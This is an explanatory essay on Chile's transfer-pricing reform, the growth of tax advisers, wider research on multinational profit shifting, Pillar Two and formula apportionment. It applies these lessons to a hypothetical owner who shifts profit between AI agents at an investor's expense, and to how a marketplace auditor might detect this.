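The clearest effect was on tax advisers. Before the reform, the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had two transfer-pricing consultants each in Chile. Within about three years they had 95 in total, according to the heads of their pricing departments. Online career profiles show a smaller rise, from 9 to 67, and no similar growth among other tax consultants.

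Twenty interviews with advisers, company tax staff and auditors showed how this happened. Most companies first hired consultants because they couldn't manage the new forms themselves. One company said it spent as much on its pricing documents as on its entire income tax return. To fill in the forms, the consultants had to organise all of a company's dealings with its affiliates, which showed them where it could save tax. They then sold the company advice on those savings as well.

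A common recommendation was to buy services such as marketing and human resources from a few well-chosen countries. The tax data show this shift. The number of countries in which multinationals paid affiliates fell by 36% relative to the number in which they paid unrelated parties, and the fall came from countries that are not tax havens. A company that reorganises like this can document an acceptable price for every payment and still record its profit where tax is low.

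Marlow could do the same without overcharging A. In the original example, a fair price of $30,000 for document processing left A with $70,000 and the investor with $28,000. Suppose Marlow has B sign the customers instead, and B hires A to write the contract reviews for A's costs plus $10,000. If independent reviewers earn a similar margin, the fee passes a price test, but the investor gets only $4,000. To catch this, the auditor has to ask whether an independent A would have given up its customers without payment.

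Bustos and colleagues use a simple model to explain why stricter enforcement may achieve so little. In a country with tax rate *t*, a company reports a profit rate of

*r* = *f* + (*θ*/*F*)(*t̄* − *t*)

where *f* is its true profit rate, *t̄* is its average tax rate across countries, *F* is the strength of enforcement, and *θ* is its accountants' skill at avoiding detection. Suppose *θ* and *F* are both 1, the local tax rate is 25% and the average is 20%. A company with a true profit rate of 15% then reports 10%. Doubling enforcement raises the reported rate to 12.5%. But if the new paperwork leads the company to hire advisers who are twice as skilled, it reports 10% again.

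According to the model, penalties reduce shifting more than paperwork does, because higher penalties make advisers' schemes less profitable while more forms make advisers more useful. It's less clear that a bigger audit budget would have helped in Chile. Some consultants thought the authority was missing out on a lot of money, but another said, "The more audits, the better it is for the Big Four." Many of the auditors left for those firms, which paid much better, and one of the firms hired the official who had written the regulation.

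### Do other countries' results agree?

Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato (2025), in *Do Transfer Pricing Reforms Lead to a Boom in Tax Consultants?*, looked for the same growth in advisers elsewhere. Relative to similar professions, the number of transfer pricing specialists grew by about 160% in Chile, 70% in Uruguay and 58% in Spain after each country tightened its rules. The number did not change significantly in Colombia, which already had fairly strict rules and plenty of specialists. (These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The paper gives the average increase as 175%, but its estimate converts to about 43%.) The study did not measure profit shifting, so it doesn't show that the other reforms failed.

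American evidence also suggests that companies respond to enforcement by hiring. DePaul, Krupa and Mullaney, in *Tax Audits and Accounting Labor Investment*, found that companies took on about three more accounting staff after a tax audit, an increase of 5.3%. Some of the new staff may just have kept better records. But staff can also bring avoidance methods with them. Barrios and Gallemore (2023), in *Tax Planning Knowledge Diffusion via the Labor Market*, found that this happened when companies hired from the tax departments of aggressive tax avoiders.

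Other studies are more favourable to enforcement, and an earlier version of the Chile paper, Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues (2023), reviews several of them. Lohse and Riedel (2013) followed European multinationals over time and, contrary to the Chilean result, found that their reported earnings responded less to tax rates in countries that required pricing documents. Cross-country studies can cover many reforms, but countries that introduce these rules may also be changing other things. The Chile study covers only one country's reform, though it can compare the same company's payments to affiliates and to unrelated parties. Wier (2020) found a result closer to Chile's in South Africa, where mispricing did not fall significantly after a reform based on OECD rules.

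Requiring companies to report their profit and tax country by country may work better, possibly because these reports show where the whole group's profit ends up, which is harder to explain away than a single price. A study of this requirement in the EU found that it raised large multinationals' effective tax rates by one to two percentage points, according to a research digest from ITO, which an AI tool helps to compile. The same companies' sales fell by 5%, possibly because of the extra tax.

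Changing the reward for profit shifting can affect it more than checking prices does. Liu, Schmidt-Eisenlohr and Guo (2019) found that mispricing rose substantially after the UK largely stopped taxing its companies' foreign profits. Brounstein (2023) found that dividend payments to tax havens fell significantly after Ecuador introduced a financial transactions tax, which did not require anyone to decide whether a price was fair.

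### Affiliates' prices and strangers' prices

*Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms* (Bernard, Jensen and Schott, 2006) compared what each company charged affiliates and unrelated buyers for the same product, exported from the United States to the same country, by the same kind of transport, in the same month. Companies charged affiliates substantially less. The gap was wider for exports to countries with lower corporate taxes, where a low price shifts profit out of reach of American tax.

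But part of that gap seems to have come from companies' power to charge unrelated buyers a high mark-up, rather than from tax avoidance, because the gap was also wider for specialised products than for commodities, and for larger exporters. An auditor could likewise overestimate value shifting by attributing to it the whole gap between B's prices for A and for outsiders. How the gap changes with the owner's incentive to shift value is better evidence than its size alone.

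*Knocking on Tax Haven's Door* (Davies and co-authors, 2018) used French data to separate these effects. It found almost no tax avoidance through export prices outside tax havens, and traced most of the lost revenue to about 450 companies exporting to ten havens. A tax authority could therefore recover much of the money by auditing a small number of companies. That may not hold everywhere, because Liu and co-authors found that British mispricing was concentrated in non-haven countries with low to medium tax rates. An auditor should find out where shifting is concentrated in a particular market before deciding whom to examine.

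### How much profit moves

According to Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023) estimate that multinationals shift over 35% of their profits to low-tax countries. They put the resulting loss at about 9% of corporate tax revenue worldwide and 12% in Chile. The Chilean figure is consistent with the 20% loss mentioned earlier, because the 20% is a share of the tax multinationals pay, which is about 60% of Chile's corporate tax.

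Economists disagree about estimates of this kind partly because adding up company accounts can count the same profit twice. Suppose an Irish subsidiary earns €100 million and pays it as a dividend to a Dutch holding company in the same group. If both companies record the money as income, the total is €200 million. Blouin and Robinson (2020) argued that this problem had inflated estimates of profit in tax havens. The Chile study avoids the problem by using payments between companies, which also means it can't give a worldwide total.

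Researchers and campaigners also disagree about what should count as shifting. The Chilean test picks up lawful tax planning as well as false prices, so total shifting does not measure how much auditors could recover by enforcing existing law. Campaigners tend to quote the gains from changing the law. Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) estimates that $394 billion is at stake in a UN proposal and criticises the EU and UK for opposing it.

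### The global minimum tax

Governments have responded partly by reducing the gain from profit shifting. Under the global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country, and a top-up tax makes up any shortfall. For example, a group that moved €100 of profit from a country with a 25% tax rate to one with no corporate tax used to save €25. With a 15% minimum, it saves only €10, and tax authorities don't have to prove that the group's internal prices were wrong to collect the top-up.

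The tax was raising substantial sums by late 2026. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. So companies are paying more tax, but the money is going to low-tax countries because companies still record profits there. The internal price therefore still affects which country collects the tax.

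The minimum tax also has gaps. It leaves the €10 saving in the example in place, and it doesn't apply to smaller groups. Speck asks whether countries will now compete for multinationals through tax incentives instead. According to ITO's digest, one economic model predicts that tax havens will charge large multinationals 15% while cutting rates for smaller companies.

The largest gap in the minimum tax is the carve-out for the United States. It exempts groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries would charge on profits recorded outside their borders, but a low-tax country can still collect a top-up on profits recorded within its own. In November 2026, Baker (2026) was still asking in *KPMG's Tim Sarson on the UK Budget, pillar two, and taxing billionaires* whether the minimum tax had survived the carve-out.

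For Marlow's investor, the equivalent would be a guaranteed minimum payment. If the contract guaranteed $20,000 a month, Marlow could reduce the investor's $28,000 by at most $8,000, whatever price B charged. But Marlow would also owe the $20,000 in a month when A earned nothing even without profit shifting, so it would probably ask for something in return, such as a cut in the investor's share of A's profit.

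### Dividing profit by formula

Formula apportionment, which the OECD rejects as an alternative to arm's-length pricing, divides a group's total profit among countries by a formula, so internal prices don't affect the result. Suppose a group earns a profit of €100 million, and one country has 60% of its sales and 20% of its payroll. If the formula weights sales and payroll equally, that country can tax €40 million. It could tax €60 million if the formula used only sales, but €20 million if it used only payroll, so countries have good reason to argue about the formula.

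Companies also have a reason to change whatever the formula measures. They might move staff to a low-tax country, or sell through an independent distributor there so that the sale counts as local. American states already divide companies' profits by formula, but countries would have to revise many tax treaties to do the same. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some UN members support requiring countries to renegotiate treaties to fit a new UN tax convention.

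A private contract is much easier to change. Before any overcharging, the investor's $28,000 was 35% of the $80,000 that A and B earned together. If Marlow had promised 35% of their combined profit instead of 40% of A's, the prices A and B charged each other would not affect the investor's share. But Marlow could still move profit to C, D or a new agent. The contract would have to cover every agent that might take over A's work, much as a cap on computing time has to apply to the owner.

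A formula based on measured activity would be easier to manipulate, because Marlow could move computing hours from A to B by changing a setting, while moving a factory to another country takes years. Suppose the contract divides A and B's $80,000 by computing hours, and A uses 6,000 of their 10,000. A gets $48,000, and the investor's 40% of that is $19,200. If Marlow runs 2,000 hours of A's work on B's account, A's share falls to $32,000 and the investor's to $12,800.

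### What carries over to agents

A marketplace that only asks Marlow to justify its prices may get excellent documents without changing Marlow's behaviour. In Chile, good documents required expensive experts, but Marlow could have a language model justify every sale at almost no cost. The marketplace's own records are therefore better evidence than Marlow's explanations.

The Chilean method is also useful to an auditor of agents, though nobody appears to have tried it on them. The auditor would look for a date when Marlow's incentive changed, such as the day the investor acquired its share of A's profit, and check whether B's price to A changed more than strangers' prices did. For example:

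| Credits per batch | Before the investor arrived | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's price from B | 9.2 | 14 | +4.8 |
| Strangers' median price | 8.8 | 9 | +0.2 |

B's price rose by 4.6 credits more than the market price. A general rise in processing costs can't explain the difference, because it would have raised prices between strangers too. Faster delivery could explain it, if B introduced that at the same time. A single jump is also weak evidence because Marlow had little reason to set the earlier price carefully. The auditor could be more confident if many owners' internal prices moved in the profitable direction whenever an outsider gained or lost a stake.

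Tax authorities usually know who owns whom, although Bustos and colleagues had to use commercial databases to find some multinationals that had not disclosed their status to the Chilean authorities. In a marketplace, if some agents treated as unrelated in fact shared an owner, a comparison like the one above would understate shifting.

Agents leave fuller logs than companies do, and auditors can rerun the agents. Chilean companies reported their 2012 transactions in 2013, whereas a marketplace could check prices every day. These differences make frequent audits cheaper, and frequency may affect how owners behave. In Uganda, repeated audits raised companies' value-added tax bills, while single audits had no significant effect, according to ITO's digest. Value-added tax involves different records and methods of evasion, so this is only weak evidence that an owner of agents would respond similarly.

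The auditor's main disadvantage is that agents can appear and disappear quickly. Bustos and colleagues could follow the same companies for nine years, but Marlow could retire B after a week and give its work to a new agent with no history. An auditor who compares each agent before and after a rule change would then lose track of the agents that matter. The auditor needs to follow the owner's total profit and record which agent serves each group of customers, so that a transfer of A's business is visible even when every invoice looks fair.

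Bustos and colleagues also suggest regulating the advisers, for example by requiring them to tell the tax authority about new tax-saving strategies they sell. A marketplace could ask the same of companies that sell software for dividing work among agents. If a hundred owners bought a tool that moved profit away from investors, examining the tool once would take less work than auditing each owner. This wouldn't catch an owner that wrote its own software, and writing it is much easier for Marlow than setting up a tax department was for a Chilean company.
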